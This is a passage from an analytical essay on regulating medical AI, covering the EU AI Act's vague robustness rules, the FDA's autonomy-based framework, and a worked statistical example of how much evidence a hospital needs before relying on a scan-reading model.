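Even when the article applies, companies may not know how to comply. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, criticise it for setting general goals without metrics or acceptable thresholds. For example, it doesn't settle whether a hospital model that loses five percentage points of accuracy on a new scanner is robust enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also identify shortcomings in these provisions. The existing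 European technical document on the robustness of neural networks does not help much. Tamponi and colleagues report that it describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system in an open-ended setting could do.

One proposal is that developers specify which aspect of performance has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. For a model that reads CT scans, the changes might include the scanner, the patient's size and the radiation dose. General standards would define shared terms, and separate standards for each field would set out the relevant risks and tests. Developers could add new tests to a shared collection to keep the guidance up to date with the technology. This would make the law much easier to apply to known changes, though a list of tests cannot cover changes nobody has thought of.

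The Act's vagueness is understandable. It covers both exam marking and medical scans, so it cannot set a single threshold, and lawmakers expected technical standards to fill in the details. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard under the Act, on how companies manage quality, and the European Parliament reports that the rest were still in development.

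Other critics object that the Act requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that its demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the delay has only bought time. MedTech Europe, which represents manufacturers, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption while medical devices did not. It wanted a single set of rules within existing medical device law. These complaints are compatible with the criticism that the Act is vague. A company that doesn't know what it has to prove may spend more on compliance than one with a strict but clear target, and patients may be no safer.

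### Requirements that rise with autonomy

A system whose output a person checks does not need to be as reliable as one that acts alone. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in 10% of tasks, and a reviewer catches 90% of those mistakes. Then 1% of tasks end with an uncaught serious mistake. To do equally well without a reviewer, an agent would have to make serious mistakes a tenth as often. Programmers can therefore benefit from an assistant whose code they have to correct, even if it is not reliable enough to change a bank's records unattended.

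American regulators are considering a rule of this type. On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA's proposed framework as assessing how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The framework ranges from tools that give patients information to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the idea in principle but wants refinements.

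The evidence required before deployment should depend on both how autonomously a system acts and how much harm its mistakes can do. A system that files appointment letters can act alone with modest evidence of reliability, because its mistakes do little harm and staff can correct them. A system that only advises a surgeon during an operation may still need strong evidence, because the surgeon has seconds to decide and cannot undo a cut.

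It is hard to measure how much protection the reviewer provides. People become less attentive when a system is nearly always right, and those under time pressure may approve its output without reading it. If the reviewer in the example catches only half of the mistakes, 5% of tasks end in harm instead of 1%. If a doctor accepts every suggestion, the system is autonomous in practice, however it is labeled. Regulators should require evidence of how often reviewers catch mistakes in normal working conditions, and relax the requirements for the system only as far as that evidence justifies.

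### The cost of waiting

A standard can also harm people by keeping a useful system out of use. The Chamber warns that a badly designed framework could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. Its members would profit from lighter rules, but such a delay would still harm patients.

Suppose the invented hospital has 50 patients a year with the dangerous condition, and its doctors miss 5% of them, or 2.5 a year. If the doctors used the scan-reading model as an additional reader and it caught half of those, it would prevent 1.25 missed diagnoses a year. Testing the model for three years before any use would therefore mean about four missed diagnoses that it would have prevented, and testing it for 60 years would mean 75.

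This calculation assumes that the model helps, which is what the test is meant to find out. The model might make doctors less careful, for example. If it still caught half of what they missed, it would do more harm than good once their own miss rate rose above 10%. It could also cause needless biopsies. A randomised trial like MASAI is a good way to limit both kinds of loss, because half of the patients get any benefit while researchers measure it.

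How much evidence to demand also depends on whether the decision is reversible. A hospital that uses a model as an additional reader of scans can switch it off the day staff find a fault. The hospital can't easily do so if it has dismissed the radiologists who used to do the work, or if younger radiologists have never learned to read scans without help. Evidence good enough for a reversible trial may therefore be too weak for a permanent change in staffing.

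For driverless cars, waiting for complete proof would be self-defeating. Most of the evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes comes from their use on public roads. If regulators had required that evidence before the first driverless trip, nobody could have collected it.

### A decision about the scan-reading model

The company now offers the hospital its model, claiming that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous cases. The hospital sees 50 such cases a year, so by the rule of three it would need about 60 years without a miss to confirm the claim. By then, the hospital would have replaced its scanners and the company its software many times.

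Suppose the hospital runs the model for three years without showing its results to doctors, then compares them with the final diagnoses. If the model catches all 150 cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 2%. That could still mean up to one missed patient a year, compared with one in 20 years at the company's claimed rate. A model that misses 1% of cases, ten times the claimed rate, would have a 22% chance of catching all 150. If the model misses one of the 150, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 3.1%.

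The record omits cases that both the doctors and the model missed, unless the disease showed itself later, so the 2% does not reflect them. The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model could avoid missing any cases by flagging every patient. If this model flags 5% of the roughly 5,000 patients a year who do not have the condition, it will raise about 250 false alarms.

| Standard | Result after three clean years | What the hospital could permit |
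|---|---|---|
| At most one miss in 1,000 | Not proved; the evidence supports "below 2%" | Only uses that are safe at a 2% miss rate |
| At least as good as the hospital's doctors, who miss 5% | Met for this condition | Use for this condition, after a check for new kinds of mistake |
| Safety case for stated conditions | Depends on who else reads the scan | An additional reader, or sorting the queue, for the patients and scanners tested |
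| Local validation and staged release | First stage passed | Gradual use of this version, with follow-up and pooled data |

Under a strict numerical standard, the hospital cannot rely on the company's figure, and the company should replace it with the weaker claim of "below 2%". IEC 61508 does not normally govern diagnostic software, but it is a useful comparison. One miss a year, or about one in 8,760 hours, is 11 times the highest rate allowed for the standard's lowest safety level. Even the company's original claim would meet only that level.

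**A comparison with doctors.** If the hospital's doctors miss 5% of these cases, 59 cases without a miss are enough to show that the model does better, and the hospital sees that many in 14 months. If the doctors miss only 1%, it takes 299 cases, or six years. A hospital with excellent doctors needs much more evidence before replacing them, which is reasonable because it has more to lose. Either way, the hospital must first measure its doctors' miss rate, which takes careful follow-up of patients.

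The hospital could have a doctor read every scan before seeing the model's output, and investigate anything that either finds. A patient is then missed only if both fail. If the doctor misses 5% of cases and the model misses 2%, multiplying the two rates gives 0.1%, the one in 1,000 that the company claimed, but this assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a tenth of the cases are faint, and the doctor misses half of the faint ones, the model misses a fifth of them, and both catch all the others. Their separate miss rates are still 5% and 2%, but together they miss 10% × 50% × 20% of cases, or 1%.

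This miss rate is ten times what the simple multiplication suggests, but still a fifth of the doctor's own. Whatever the model's accuracy, adding a reader cannot increase the number of missed cases if doctors read as carefully as before. The arrangement will also produce about five false alarms a week, some of which will lead to unnecessary tests.

The hospital could instead use the model more narrowly, to sort the queue so that doctors read the most worrying scans first but still read all of them. A miss then delays a diagnosis but does not prevent it. The hospital should set a maximum wait for every scan, because otherwise patients whom the model ranks low could wait indefinitely when the hospital is busy. It should also restrict this use to the types of scanner and patient in the three-year test, and have staff check that each scan qualifies.

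Twenty similar hospitals that together see 1,000 cases a year could pool the required 3,000 in three years. The pooled result would support the company's general claim, but it applies only to the hospitals' average. If the model missed 2% of cases at one hospital and none at the other 19, the average would be one in 1,000. Each hospital therefore still needs its own test to check that the model doesn't do unusually badly there. In three years, that test can rule out a miss rate above 2%, but not one much lower.

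The hospital should also keep its 150 scans secret from the company. The hospital can then test each new version of the model in a day and reject any that misses cases the old version caught. The scans become less informative if the company learns from the results which changes help, and they will gradually become outdated as scanners and patients change.

The hardest proposal to judge is letting the model clear patients without a doctor. The hospital should refuse, even though the evidence seems to favour the model on this one condition, where it misses at most 2% of cases and doctors miss 5%. The 150 cases test only that condition, but a doctor looking at a scan may also notice another disease, including one the model was never trained to recognise. The hospital would also have trouble discovering the model's mistakes. If the model missed one patient a year and doctors re-read a random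 5% of the cleared scans, they would take 20 years on average to find the first miss.

The hospital could reconsider if pooled data supported the original claim, tests covered the other dangerous conditions, and it could reliably trace what happened to the patients the model cleared. A remote clinic, where a scan may wait a week for a doctor, might decide differently. If tests there gave similar results, the clinic could let the model send patients to hospital at once, provided a doctor still read the remaining scans when one became available.
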